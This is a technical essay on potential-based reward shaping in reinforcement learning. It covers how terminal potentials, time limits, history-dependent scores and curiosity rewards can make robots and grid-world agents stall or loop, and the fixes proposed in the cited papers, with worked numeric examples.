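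*Event2Reward* (2026), a method for learning progress models from annotated events in robot recordings, uses this form. The robot receives the environment's own reward plus β times the discounted difference in predicted progress, where β is normally 1 and terminal states have zero potential. Changing β preserves policy invariance, because β times a potential is another potential. The model is also meant to predict lower progress when the robot loses something it had achieved, so that harmful actions do not earn a positive shaping reward. Policy invariance does not depend on this, but learning is likely to be faster if these predictions are accurate.

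The discounted form needs an outcome reward alongside it. Without one, insertion, holding still, and a failed attempt followed by holding still are all worth −0.9, as is every other policy, so the robot has no incentive to stall or to finish. The progress-difference reward does favour finishing when finishing is certain and the goal has the highest score. This makes it tempting when nobody has a reliable test of success, since the progress model alone then seems to define the task. An engineer who switches to the discounted form in that situation removes the incentive to stall but gives the robot no incentive to finish.

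### Paying for the level of progress

The progress-level reward creates a far stronger reason to stall. Holding the peg at the mouth of the hole earns 0.9 per step, so with γ = 0.99, holding it there indefinitely gives a discounted return of 0.9/(1 − 0.99) = 90. Inserting it earns a single reward of 1 and ends the episode, so stalling is better even if insertion is certain to succeed. A completion bonus would have to exceed 89 to make finishing worthwhile, so an outcome reward of 1 makes almost no difference.

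*SCoCaT* (Arora, Marsal I Castan and colleagues, 2026) proves the general case in a study of spacecraft docking. Suppose a spacecraft receives a reward of R per step just outside the docking position, and docking ends the episode with no further reward. Hovering forever is worth R/(1 − γ), while docking after k steps is worth only R(1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ), so docking is worse whenever it happens. If the spacecraft instead keeps receiving reward after it docks, hovering is better only if its reward per step is higher than the reward for being docked.

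Arora and colleagues' own docking task is of this second kind. The reward for hovering is 0.99 times the reward for being docked, so docking should be slightly better. But they also trained with a safety method that treats each violation as a chance that the episode ends there, which reduces all later rewards. A speed limit near the docking port made violations likely during the approach. If being docked carries a 30% chance of termination per step under this method, hovering is better whenever its reward is more than 2.3% of the reward for being docked. A simulated satellite trained this way entered the docking corridor in 3.7% of episodes and never completed the task. When they added a separate reward for meeting the docking tolerances, which the safety method did not reduce, the satellite completed the task in 79.4% of episodes.

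*Fiatlux* avoids the problem for its completion bonuses by giving each one only once. As Bushuyeu and colleagues explain, a bulb stays seated in its socket, so a bonus at every step would reward the robot for waiting until time runs out instead of finishing. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for reward functions written by language models. Repeated bonuses can favour longer episodes or delayed endings. One-time bonuses cannot accumulate, but they can still change which route the agent prefers.

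*Dejavu* (2025) reports a practical case of stalling under a level reward. Its robot policy learns from stored experience and earned reward for visual similarity to a retrieved example. The agent could find a similar-looking pose and keep "vibrating in place" without getting closer to completing the task. The remedy includes a term that rewards movement toward the retrieved next frame and ignores movement away from it. On its own, this term would repeat the flaw in the bicycle experiment, because an agent could move away and return repeatedly, collecting the reward each time.

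### Paying only for new records

To avoid rewarding the same improvement twice, a designer can reward only new records, as Nichol and colleagues did in the *Sonic* games. The robot earns the amount by which its score exceeds its previous best in the episode, and nothing otherwise. It therefore gains nothing by moving back and forth after the first pass, and it is not penalized for falling back.

The table compares this rule with the others for the risky insertion. Every row uses γ = 0.99, an outcome reward of 1 and the same 20-step recovery after a failure.

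| Reward | Hold still for ever | Insert the peg | Fail, recover, then hold still | Success chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress-level | 90 | 2 | 73.6 | No chance is high enough |
| Progress-difference | 0 | 1.1 | −0.16 | 0.13 |
| New records only | 0 | 1.1 | 0 | Any above 0 |
| Potential-based | −0.9 | 0.1 | −0.9 | Any above 0 |

Rewarding only record progress removes the incentive to stall at the hole, but the agent also keeps its reward for progress that it later destroys. Suppose a rushed method brings the peg to the mouth of the hole after 10 steps but always ends up breaking it, while a careful method inserts it after 30 steps. For simplicity, let each method raise the score in a single jump. Without an outcome reward, the rushed method receives 0.9 × 0.99¹⁰ = 0.81 and the careful one 0.99³⁰ = 0.74, so the robot gets a higher return by breaking the peg. Under the progress-difference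 reward, the rushed method would lose nearly all of its reward when the peg broke.

Bushuyeu and colleagues reject the record rule for moving objects because, they argue, a robot could carry the old bulb almost to the disposal crate, drop it, and keep nearly full credit without disposing of it. With their difference rule, the undiscounted rewards add up to the score at the end of the episode, regardless of the best score along the way.

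The example is weaker than the principle because the benchmark's score measures how much of the initial distance between bulb and crate the robot has removed, and a bulb lying on the floor beside the crate is still close to it. The difference rule would also leave most of the credit in place. The two rules give different rewards if the bulb rolls away or the robot carries it off again. If the bulb stays where it fell, the benchmark has to rely on its penalty for dropping the bulb and its bonuses for proper disposal.

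They do use the record rule in a separate ladder-climbing task, where the robot earns reward for each new maximum height and nothing for climbing the same rung again. The rule ignores lost height, but this is easier to defend here because a fall carries its own large penalty and ends the episode, so the height reward does not also need to take back what the robot earned on the way up.

Another variant penalizes every step that fails to beat the best progress so far. In *APEX*, Wang, Leng and colleagues (2026) train a humanoid robot to climb onto high platforms with a reward of 0 for each step that sets a new record and −1 for every other step. With γ = 0.99, stalling for ever would give a discounted return of −100. The size of an improvement doesn't affect the reward, which they regard as an advantage because the robot has no reason to rush while it finds support for its hands and feet. However,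 the robot can also avoid more penalties by dividing the same climb into many tiny improvements. It would still move towards the goal, but it would have little reason to arrive soon.

Rewarding only new records also makes the reward sensitive to a single mistaken estimate. If a progress model's estimates on successive steps are 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, the record rule gives a reward of 0.8 for the false peak and then nothing until the score exceeds 0.9. The progress-difference reward also gives 0.8 but subtracts 0.7 on the next step. Yong and colleagues, who reward records, wait until an attempt is over, compare each estimate with the median of its neighbours, and discard isolated peaks before calculating any reward. This works for a brief hallucination, but not for a model that consistently gives a resting peg the score of an inserted one, because there is no isolated peak to remove.

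## What happens when an episode ends

The proof that adds up the shaping rewards assumes an endless episode. Real episodes stop when the robot finishes the task, breaks something or runs out of time, and after T steps the total shaping reward is

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

The agent's actions determine which state the episode ends in and often when it ends. The first term therefore gives the agent an extra reward for ending the episode in a high-scoring state, whether or not the task is complete.

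### A reward for where the episode stops

Suppose the experimenter stops every episode after 50 steps. A robot then holding the peg at the mouth of the hole keeps 0.99⁵⁰ × 0.9 = 0.54 in shaping reward, while a robot whose peg is lying on the table keeps nothing. The shaping again rewards waiting near the goal, even though it had the potential-based form at every step.

This matters most when an attempt can fail. Suppose insertion earns an outcome reward of 1 and has a terminal potential of zero, but the potential stays at 0.9 if time runs out at the hole. As before, a failed attempt drops the score to 0, and the robot needs 20 steps to recover. With 30 steps left, it can fail and return to the hole in time, so its return is no lower than if it had held still. With k steps left, where k is 20 or less, it cannot recover in time, and trying is better than holding still only if the chance of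 success exceeds 0.9 × 0.99^k. This threshold is 0.74 with 20 steps left, 0.81 with 10 and 0.89 on the last step. If a failed attempt breaks the peg, the same formula applies however much time is left, and the threshold with 50 steps left is 0.54. With the outcome reward alone, trying would be better than holding still whenever there was any chance of success.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) illustrates the problem with an agent that chooses between two end states. The first gives no outcome reward but has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives an outcome reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. If the start state has a potential of 0, shaping makes the first worth 1,000γ and the second worth 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the first whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. These potentials are extreme, but for any fixed γ some choice of potentials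 reverses the decision.

Ng and colleagues left the shaping reward undefined in goal states because the agent takes no actions there. Grześ points out that a goal state's potential still matters, because it enters the reward for the step that leads into that state.

### Setting the last potential to zero

His remedy is to count the potential as zero in whatever state the episode ends, even if it ends only because of a step limit. The shaping rewards then add up to −Φ(s_0) for every episode. If time runs out while the robot holds the peg at the hole, its last shaping reward is 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 instead of −0.009. This only takes back what the robot earned by bringing the peg there. A robot that inserts the peg on the last step also receives −0.9, together with its outcome reward of 1. The rule applies only at the end of an episode, so the same position keeps its potential of 0.9 when the robot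 passes through it earlier.

It is tempting to drop the last shaping reward altogether. Grześ proposed this in his 2010 doctoral thesis and rejects it in the 2017 paper. The remaining rewards add up to

γ^(T−1) Φ(s_(T−1)) − Φ(s_0)

so the problem moves back one step, from the last state to the one before it.

Terminal potentials other than zero can also be safe. Grześ shows that, without discounting, any constant works if all end states share it. With discounting, a shared constant C leaves an extra term γ^T C in the return, which favours early endings when C is positive and is harmless if every episode has the same length. In the peg task, the designer could leave the potential at 1 after a successful insertion and set it to zero for every other ending. This would have the same effect as raising the outcome reward from 1 to 1.99. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*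 (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general sufficient condition: at every step t, the expected value of γ^(T−t)Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_t) must not depend on the agent's action at that step. For an ordinary progress score, a terminal potential of zero is the simplest way to meet this condition.

### Deadlines and time limits

Whether zero is right at a time limit depends on why the limit exists. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a widely used software interface for reinforcement learning tasks, distinguishes termination from truncation. Termination means the agent has reached a terminal state, and truncation means time ran out when the agent could have continued. If a race terminates after a set number of laps, a driving agent should plan for that number, but if the experimenter truncates the episode there, the agent should drive as if the race would continue.

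*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) compared three ways of treating a time limit in a small grid with two goals, worth 50 and 20. Each move had a reward of -1, and episodes stopped after three steps. One agent treated the limit as a real ending and could see how much time remained. It went to the nearest goal if it could get there in time, and otherwise stayed where it was. A second agent treated the limit as a training convenience, not part of the task, and learned to go for the goal worth 50. The standard agent treated the limit as a real ending but could not see how much time remained. It always headed for the nearest goal, even when it could not get there in time.

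When the deadline is real, the state should include the remaining time. A peg at the hole with 40 steps left is then a different state from a peg at the hole with none left. The second state is terminal, so it gets zero potential under the usual rule for terminal states. An agent that can see the clock may behave differently near the end. In experiments by Pardo and colleagues, a simulated one-legged robot learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, because falling over no longer made it lose any reward.

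If an episode's time limit exists only for convenience, the learner should estimate the return that would have followed and add it to the last reward, which is called bootstrapping. With this method, a one-legged robot trained in 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps.

Bootstrapping also changes what should happen to the last potential. A learner trained on shaped rewards estimates shaped values, and by the theorem's formula the shaped value of the last state is V(s_T) − Φ(s_T). Adding its discounted value to the shaping rewards gives

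γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0) + γ^T [V(s_T) − Φ(s_T)] = γ^T V(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

The last potential cancels on its own, so the designer doesn't need to set it to zero. If the designer does set it to zero, the term −γ^T Φ(s_T) remains and penalizes the robot for being near the goal when time runs out. Grześ's rule avoids this penalty because it sets both the last potential and the value of the last state to zero.

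The table shows what remains when a 50-step episode times out with the peg at the hole, assuming the value estimates are accurate.

| Treatment of the last step | No value estimated beyond the limit | Value estimated beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Potential stays at 0.9 | +0.54 | 0 |
| Potential set to zero | 0 | −0.54 |
| Last shaping reward dropped | +0.55 | +0.006 |

### Two implementations from October 2026

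*Event2Reward* and a second robotics paper from the same month both reward discounted differences in learned progress, but they treat the last step differently.

In simulation, *Event2Reward* sets the next potential to zero at both terminations and truncations, and stops estimating future value at the same points. The potential therefore cancels in every update, and shaping does not change the objective. The method computes one reward for each chunk of up to five actions. If a chunk lasts k steps, the method discounts the next potential by γ^k, which the cancellation also requires. Shaping preserves the time-limited objective, with limits between 220 and 520 steps. The policy receives camera views, the robot's joint and gripper readings, and a proposed action, but not the remaining time. The confusion that Pardo and colleagues describe can therefore still occur, with or without shaping.

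In the real-robot experiments, the appendix sets the potential to zero in absorbing terminal states, but episodes could also end at a step limit, which was 190 steps for inserting a plug. If the potential isn't set to zero at that limit, policy invariance depends on the learner estimating the return beyond it. Without that estimate, ending an episode with the plug held at the socket and a score of 0.9 would leave a term of 0.999¹⁹⁰ × 0.9 = 0.74 in the return.

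The other paper, *AtomicRL* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), describes a method for training robots on tasks made up of several subtasks. Its potential combines the number of completed subtasks with progress in the current one, so a robot halfway through the fourth of six subtasks has a potential of about 0.58. The shaping reward is zero on every terminal transition, including timeouts. Grześ rejected this shortcut, which leaves the term γ^(T−1)Φ(s_(T−1)) in the agent's return.

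With a shaping weight of 1, a robot that waits at the hole until time runs out would keep 0.55, unless the learner also estimates the value beyond the time limit. The rule also affects the choice between two methods that both always succeed. Suppose both start from a score of 0. One inserts the peg after 30 steps, directly from a position with a score of 0.5, and the other takes 50 steps and finishes from the mouth of the hole. The outcome reward alone gives returns of 0.75 and 0.61, so the faster method is better. When the last shaping reward is missing, the returns are 1.12 and 1.16, so the slower method has the higher return.

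Zhang and colleagues also anneal the shaping reward, reducing its weight linearly over training to a chosen fraction of its initial value. If that fraction is zero, the leftover potential disappears and the rest of training uses the outcome reward alone. Removing the shaping reward restores the original optimum, which the shaping formula had not preserved. If the fraction is above zero, a smaller distortion remains. Even annealing to zero can come too late if the policy has stopped attempting the last step, because it will rarely experience the successes it needs to learn from.

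They justify annealing differently, arguing that dense rewards help a weak policy explore but later dilute the success signal and draw the policy towards local gains. The evidence for this is thin. On ten simulated tasks, their method succeeded in 87.8% of trials without progress shaping, 89.0% with it and 89.6% with annealing. With 50 trials per task, the gain from annealing is three trials out of 500.

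### Equal returns for every failure

Setting the last potential to zero has a drawback, according to Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023) in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*. If the outcome reward is zero everywhere except at the goal, every episode that misses the goal has the same return, −Φ(s_0). When the robot starts from a score of 0, an episode that brings the peg to the hole and one that leaves it on the table both have a return of 0, so the returns don't distinguish the closer attempt. If the last potential is kept, the returns after 50 steps are 0.54 and 0. The term that rewards the robot for waiting at the hole therefore also encourages it to explore there.

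How much this matters depends on the learning algorithm. One that updates its estimates after every step still receives a positive reward when the peg approaches the hole. By Wiewiora's equivalence, this reward works like a better initial estimate, and its influence fades as the algorithm learns the value of failed episodes. Cipollone and colleagues, however, want a lasting incentive to move towards the goal. If an algorithm only compares the total returns of whole episodes, shaping doesn't help when all of the attempts fail. Some methods for training language-model agents make this comparison within a group of attempts.

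Their solution starts with a simplified model of the task, such as a map that shows only rooms and the connections between them. They solve this model and use its value function as the potential in the full task, where two learners learn from the same experience. The first chooses the actions and receives the shaped rewards, with the last potential left in place. The second receives only the outcome reward, and its policy is the final result. Shaping therefore affects the second learner's experience but not its optimal policy. In a grid world with eight rooms, this scheme outperformed shaping with the same potential set to zero at the end of the episode.

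The guarantee holds in the limit of unlimited experience. It requires the second learner to be off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions chosen by a different policy. This rules out PPO, the common algorithm AtomicRL builds on. The first learner must also keep some probability of taking every action in every state. If it comes to prefer waiting at the hole, it will attempt insertion only through random exploration, and the second learner may go a long time without a success to learn from.

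In *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024) object that running two learners doubles the computation. They prove that, in tasks with a goal, leaving the last potential in place preserves the ranking of all policies that reach the goal within the step limit. In the peg task, such policies always end with the peg inserted, so the leftover potential only makes success worth more. On the same eight-room task, a single learner with the last potential left in place did better than the two-learner scheme.

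The theorem does not cover the case that causes stagnation, in which a robot chooses between a risky insertion, which sometimes fails to reach the goal, and waiting at the hole, which never reaches it. For tasks in general, Canonaco and colleagues show that shaping preserves the optimal policy if the step limit is long enough for discounting to make the leftover potential negligible. The required length depends on the gap in expected return between the best and second-best policies. With γ = 0.99, rewards and potentials of at most 1, and a gap of 0.01, their formula requires more than 917 steps, while the peg example has 50.

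## Progress estimates that change, depend on history or depend on actions

The proofs so far assume that every state has one fixed score. A learned progress model may violate this assumption. Its scores change if engineers retrain it while the robot is learning, and some models score the same position differently depending on how the robot got there. A designer may also want to score actions instead of states. Each of these can be safe under its own condition.

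### Scores that change over time

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, let the potential depend on time as well as on the state. If the agent arrives in state s at time t and in the next state s′ at time t′, the shaping reward is

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Both terms for a visit to a state use the score the state had when the agent arrived, so they cancel as they do for a fixed potential, and the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s_0, 0). If the agent returns to the same state at time 50 and its score has changed, the new visit adds its own two terms, which also cancel.

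The potentials never have to converge for the agent to learn the shortest route. Devlin and Kudenko trained an agent in a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps, and drew a new random potential between 0 and 50 each time the agent entered a position. The agent took longer to learn than without shaping, but it still learned the shortest route. The potential averages 25 everywhere and the experiment used γ = 1, so the shaping reward averages zero for every move and only adds noise. A second test drew the potential between 0 and the distance to the goal, so moving one unit closer earned an average shaping reward of −0.5. The agent again learned the 41-step route. Devlin and Kudenko regard the first test as the worst case for this maze because its potentials carry no information, whereas those in the second test reward moving away from the goal, which is correct in some parts of the maze.

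With several agents, the guarantee is weaker. Shaping preserves the Nash equilibria (combinations of policies in which no agent gains by changing only its own policy), but it can change which equilibrium the agents reach. In a two-player coordination game, agents without shaping learned the best joint policy less than 10% of the time. Agents with random potentials learned it more often because the noise changed how they explored.

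Wiewiora proved that shaping with a fixed potential is equivalent to adding that potential to the initial Q-values. This equivalence also fails when the potential changes during learning, because Q-values set at the start cannot reflect later changes in the score.

### One score per visit

The cancellation fails if the step into a state and the step out of it use different scores for that state. Suppose a progress model scores the peg at the mouth of the hole as 0.9 on arrival but 0.7 on departure. Standing still then earns 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.191 per step, instead of the −0.009 it would earn if both scores were 0.9. Holding the peg there forever gives a discounted return of 19.1, while inserting it, with an outcome reward of 1 and a terminal potential of zero, gives 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. Stalling is optimal again, even though the reward at every step looks like a discounted difference in potential.

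In an endless episode, the shaping rewards now add up to

−Φ_dep(s_0) + Σ γ^t [Φ_arr(s_t) − Φ_dep(s_t)]

where Φ_arr and Φ_dep are the arrival and departure scores and the sum starts at t = 1. Any gap between them acts as a reward for being in that state, much like a progress-level reward. If the departure score is the higher one, the gap is a penalty, and the robot has a reason to avoid the hole.

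If the two scores for a visit to a state vary randomly around the same average, their differences average zero and do little harm. A systematic difference is more dangerous. It can arise when a model scores short clips and treats the same image differently as the last frame of one clip and the first frame of the next. Scoring each visit once and using the stored score for both the step in and the step out removes the difference.

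Many learning algorithms also keep past steps in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly. If the progress model changes, the designer must decide which scores to use for the old steps. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of rescoring them. Suppose the old model scored the peg at the hole as 0.7 and the new one scores it as 0.9. Updating only the score of the state after the step again gives a reward of 0.191 for standing still. Updating the scores of the states before and after the step gives −0.009, the ordinary reward for a fixed potential.

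Even when rescoring is consistent, the learner has to revise its action values. Raising the score at the hole by 0.2 lowers the shaped value of every action there by 0.2, although the best action stays the same. Bahrpeyma notes that the theorem does not cover how well a neural network learns when its target values change in this way.

### Scores that depend on the past

Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, replace the state with the whole history h_t, the list of states from s_0 to s_t. The shaping reward becomes

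F = γΦ(h_{t+1}) − Φ(h_t)

Each history's score is again added once and subtracted once. When the agent chooses an action, its history is already fixed, so Φ(h_t) lowers the value of every available action by the same amount.

The potential can be a constant times the number of subgoals the agent has reached so far, from an ordered list that a person supplies. This potential does not drop when the agent leaves a subgoal. Robot systems that track completed milestones use the same idea. If the potential depended only on the current state, and was high at each subgoal and zero elsewhere, the agent would lose the reward for reaching a subgoal as soon as it left.

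The best progress so far in an episode is also a function of the history, which suggests a fix for the rule that rewards only new records. Let M_t be the highest score up to time t. Rewarding the undiscounted rise, M_{t+1} − M_t, made it worthwhile for the robot to rush the peg to the hole and break it. If the reward is instead γM_{t+1} − M_t, with M set to zero at the end of the episode, the rushed and careful methods earn the same total shaping reward, so which one is better depends on the outcome reward. The robot still gets no extra penalty for falling back, but it now loses (1 − γ)M_t on every step without a new record.

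The progress score in *Robo-Dopamine* also depends on history. One of the three estimates that Tan and colleagues average adds the predicted hop to the previous step's score, so an early error carries over into later scores. Suppose the peg's score is 0.6 and the robot moves it to the hole, where the score should be 0.9. The correct hop is 0.75, but the model predicts 0.5, so the score rises only to 0.8. If the robot then moves the peg back to where it started and returns it to the hole, and the model predicts both hops correctly, the score falls to 0.53 and rises to 0.88. The peg is in the same place as before, but its score is now 0.88 instead of 0.8. Averaging with the other two estimates shrinks this difference but does not remove it.

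Such a score is a valid potential over histories, though not over states, provided the robot uses the same stored score for the step into a state and the step out of it. If the policy receives only the current image, the score's dependence on history adds noise to its reward, like the random potentials in the maze.

### Scores for actions

Advice is often about what to do, not where to be. In 2003, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended potentials to pairs of states and actions, with the shaping reward

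F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a′ is the action the agent takes next. The sum along a trajectory still cancels and leaves −Φ(s_0, a_0). But the agent chooses a_0, so this remainder can affect its decision. In terms of Q-values,

shaped Q*(s, a) = original Q*(s, a) − Φ(s, a)

The agent therefore has to add Φ(s, a) back before it compares actions. Suppose a designer wants the robot to push when the peg is at the hole, and gives that action a potential of 0.1 and all others zero. The original Q-values were 1 for pushing and 0.99 for holding still. Shaping lowers the value of pushing to 0.9, so a robot that picks the action with the higher value holds still, against the designer's advice. Adding 0.1 back to the value of pushing restores the correct order.

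### Turning advice into a potential

*Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) describes a related difficulty. If an expert gives a recommended action a potential of 1 and everything else 0, taking that action gives a shaping reward of 0 − 1 = −1 without discounting, because the agent moves from a potential of 1 to a potential of 0. To avoid this, the expert would also have to set potentials for the states and actions that follow, which requires knowing where each action leads.

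They wanted the expert to specify the reward directly, for instance A(s, a) = 1 for every recommended action. Their method learns a potential from it, as a second value function trained on the negative of the advice. Once this function has settled, it satisfies

Φ(s, a) = −A(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′, a′)]

Rearranging gives γE[Φ(s′, a′)] − Φ(s, a) = A(s, a), so the average shaping reward equals the expert's advice. The potential starts at zero, so they concluded that the agent had nothing to add back.

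The learned potential did well in its first tests. On a 20 × 20 grid, the advice rewarded moves right or down, towards the goal in the far corner. An agent that received this reward directly got worse over time because it found a loop that kept giving it reward. An agent with the learned potential learned faster than one without advice. In a second task, the agent had to balance a pole on a cart for up to 10,000 steps. In the last tenth of training, it averaged 9,982 steps with the learned potential, 9,511 with the advice added directly and 5,115 with no advice. These figures use the best discount factor for each method, but the learned potential also did best when all of them used γ = 0.8.

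Yet the two claims for the method conflict. If the average shaping reward equals the advice, the agent maximises the outcome reward plus the advice in the long run, and arbitrary advice can change the best policy. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020), which Harutyunyan co-wrote, identifies the error. From time t onward, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ_t(s, a), where Φ_t is the current potential. The agent must therefore add back this current value rather than the initial value of zero, which is correct only for the first action.

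The test used a 2 × 2 grid with a reward of 1 at the goal, γ = 0.3, and an expert who gave a reward of 1 for moving away from the goal. If the start and the goal are in opposite corners, an agent beside the goal can finish for a return of 1, or step away and back forever and collect expert rewards worth 1/(1 − 0.3²) ≈ 1.10. Over 50 runs, the 2015 method failed to converge to the shortest route, even with more exploration, while the corrected version converged.

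But the correction stops the advice from speeding up learning. With an expert who rewarded moves towards the goal, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. Once Φ has converged, adding it back exactly cancels the advice. Before then, the current Φ is more negative than the earlier values used in the rewards, so adding it back penalises the recommended actions.

### Fading the advice out

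Behboudian and colleagues instead leave the reward alone. In their method, policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), the agent learns its Q-values from the outcome reward only and learns Φ separately. It then chooses the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

Since Φ is trained on the negative of the advice, subtracting it favours recommended actions. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. From then on the agent acts on its Q-values alone, so the advice cannot affect the final policy if enough training remains. Annealing a shaping reward works similarly, but the learner's value estimates include the shaping reward and have to unlearn it, which PIES avoids by keeping the advice out of the Q-values.

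On the small grid, PIES found the shortest route despite the bad expert, and good advice made learning slightly faster. The gains were clearer on the 20 × 20 grid and the cart-pole task, where PIES learned faster than an agent without advice and the corrected 2015 method did not. However, Behboudian and colleagues chose C to suit the advice. On the small grid, the best values were 5 episodes for the bad expert and 50 for the good one. A designer who doesn't know how good the advice is can't choose C this way in advance.

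### Rewards for curiosity

An agent receives curiosity-style rewards, also called intrinsic motivation, for reaching unfamiliar states. These rewards usually depend on everything the agent has seen so far, and they can distract it. In a well-known example, an agent rewarded for surprise stops in front of a screen showing random images.

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) shows how to make such rewards safe without designing a potential. Let F_t be the curiosity reward at time t and U_t the discounted sum of curiosity rewards from then on. By definition, F_t = U_t − γU_{t+1}, which is already a discounted difference of potentials, with −U_t as the potential. Only the end of the episode needs correcting. The paper's first method gives curiosity rewards as usual and subtracts them all on the last step, after dividing each by γ once for every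 step since the agent received it. The discounted total is then zero in every episode. The proof requires that the reward at time t does not depend on later actions, which holds for most curiosity rewards.

Taking everything back at the end can teach an agent that the ends of episodes are bad, even when the episode ends at the goal. A second version therefore subtracts the running average from each curiosity reward first, so that the final correction averages zero. A more general method takes each reward back after a fixed delay of D steps, or at the end if that comes sooner. With D = 1, the payment is

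F_t − F_{t−1}/γ

For the progress-level reward F_t = Φ(s_{t+1}), this gives Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)/γ. Except at the first step, where there is no earlier reward to cancel, this is the potential-based reward divided by γ. Potential-based shaping therefore rewards the level of progress and cancels that reward one step later.

They tested these methods in a small grid world where the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The curiosity reward for the nth visit to a position was 0.02/n. With γ = 0.995, waiting one step just before the goal reduces the agent's return by 0.005, but if the agent has visited that position only once, waiting there also earns a curiosity reward of 0.01, so the agent gains by waiting. The table gives the results.

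| Curiosity reward | Training steps until convergence | Steps per episode at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | Did not converge | 635 |
| Added directly | 2.88 million | 60.5 |
| Taken back at the end | Did not converge | 636 |
| Taken back at the end, average subtracted | 1.67 million | 51.8 |
| Taken back after 10 steps | 1.17 million | 37.6 |
| Taken back after 10 steps, average subtracted | 1.50 million | 37.1 |
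| Taken back after 1 step | Did not converge | 635 |
| Taken back after 1 step, average subtracted | 2.62 million | 36.3 |

When the curiosity reward was added directly, the agent reached the goal but wandered, and a delay of 10 steps removed most of the wandering. Two of the six safe versions never learned the task, although the theorem applies to all six. With a delay of one step, the agent receives slightly negative rewards wherever curiosity stays high, just as a robot does when it stands still at a progress estimate of 0.9, and this discouraged it from exploring. When Forbes and colleagues used γ = 0.99 and a different curiosity weight, all eight schemes converged to between 35.9 and 37.4 steps, so the choice of scheme hardly affected the final policy.

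### Adjusting rewards action by action

These methods did much worse on a harder task. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested them on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where points are so rare that agents generally need curiosity to find any. An episode can last 4,500 steps, and dividing an early reward by 0.99 that many times multiplies it by more than 10^19. Corrections this large ruined the policy. The agent chose not to move at every step and never scored a point. Ordinary potential-based shaping avoids such numbers because it subtracts each bonus one step after adding it.

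A delay of one step worked best of those they tried, but it scored significantly lower than adding the curiosity reward directly. They also adapted PIES by fading out the curiosity reward halfway through training. The agent did well at first, but its performance declined as the curiosity reward approached zero and never recovered.

Their own method, ADOPS, lets the total curiosity reward depend on the agent's actions as long as it does not change which actions are best. It uses two learned value estimates, one for the outcome reward (V_E and Q_E) and one for curiosity (V_I), and calculates

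Ω = V_E − Q_E + V_I − γV_I(s′) − F

Ω is how much the curiosity reward F would have to rise for the action's combined value to equal the current policy's. If the action is worse than the policy on the outcome reward alone and Ω is not positive, the method lowers F until the action's combined value is just below the policy's. If the action is at least as good on the outcome reward and Ω is positive, the method raises F to close the gap. Otherwise it leaves F unchanged.

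For example, suppose the current policy is worth 0.5 in outcome reward and 0.2 in curiosity, and keeping the peg motionless is worth 0.4 in outcome reward. A flickering light gives this action a curiosity reward of 0.5, and V_I(s′) is 0.2. The action's combined value is 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.2 = 1.098, which exceeds the policy's 0.7, so the method cuts the curiosity reward to just under 0.102. If the curiosity reward had been 0.05, the combined value would have been 0.648, and the method would have left the reward unchanged.

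ADOPS goes beyond potential-based shaping by adjusting its shaping reward using estimates of the specific outcome reward. This does not contradict the 1999 theorem, which requires shaping rewards to be potential-based only if they must be safe for every outcome reward. For example, a shaping reward equal to the outcome reward doubles every return and changes no decision, but it is not generally potential-based.

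The guarantee, however, depends on accurate value estimates and assumes that training never settles on a policy when changing one action in one state would be clearly better. Early in training the estimates are poor, so a variant called ADOPES phases in the correction while leaving the curiosity reward in place.

Over 20 runs each, all versions of ADOPS scored significantly higher than PIES, and ADOPES also beat curiosity added directly (p = 0.038), though this evidence is modest given the number of methods compared. A version of ADOPES with half the curiosity reward learned even faster, which suggests that the standard weight was too high. Adding curiosity directly at a lower weight might therefore have closed some of the gap, but the comparison does not include this.

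## Experiments in simulated tasks on whether shaping speeds learning

Policy invariance means that shaping doesn't change which policy is best, but it doesn't guarantee that an agent will find that policy sooner. Designers add shaping rewards to shorten training, and researchers need experiments to test whether this works. Simulated tasks suit these experiments because researchers can repeat a run many times and change only the reward.

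### The grid worlds of 1999

Ng and colleagues tested their theorem on a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. In the set-up that Klassen describes, every step had a reward of −1 and γ was 1. Each move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and otherwise in a random direction. Random moves bring the agent closer as often as they take it further away, so an attempt to move towards the goal gains about 0.8 cells on average. The expected number of steps left is therefore roughly the distance along rows and columns divided by 0.8. Ng and colleagues used the negative of this number as the potential.

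This potential is close to the ideal one, V*. Without shaping, attempts to move towards the goal and away from it both earn −1. With shaping, they earn 0 and −2 on average. Ng and colleagues also tried the potential at half strength, which gives −0.5 and −1.5, so the better move still earns more although the values are wrong.

In a harder version, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential was

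Φ(s) = −t × (5 − n − 0.5)/5

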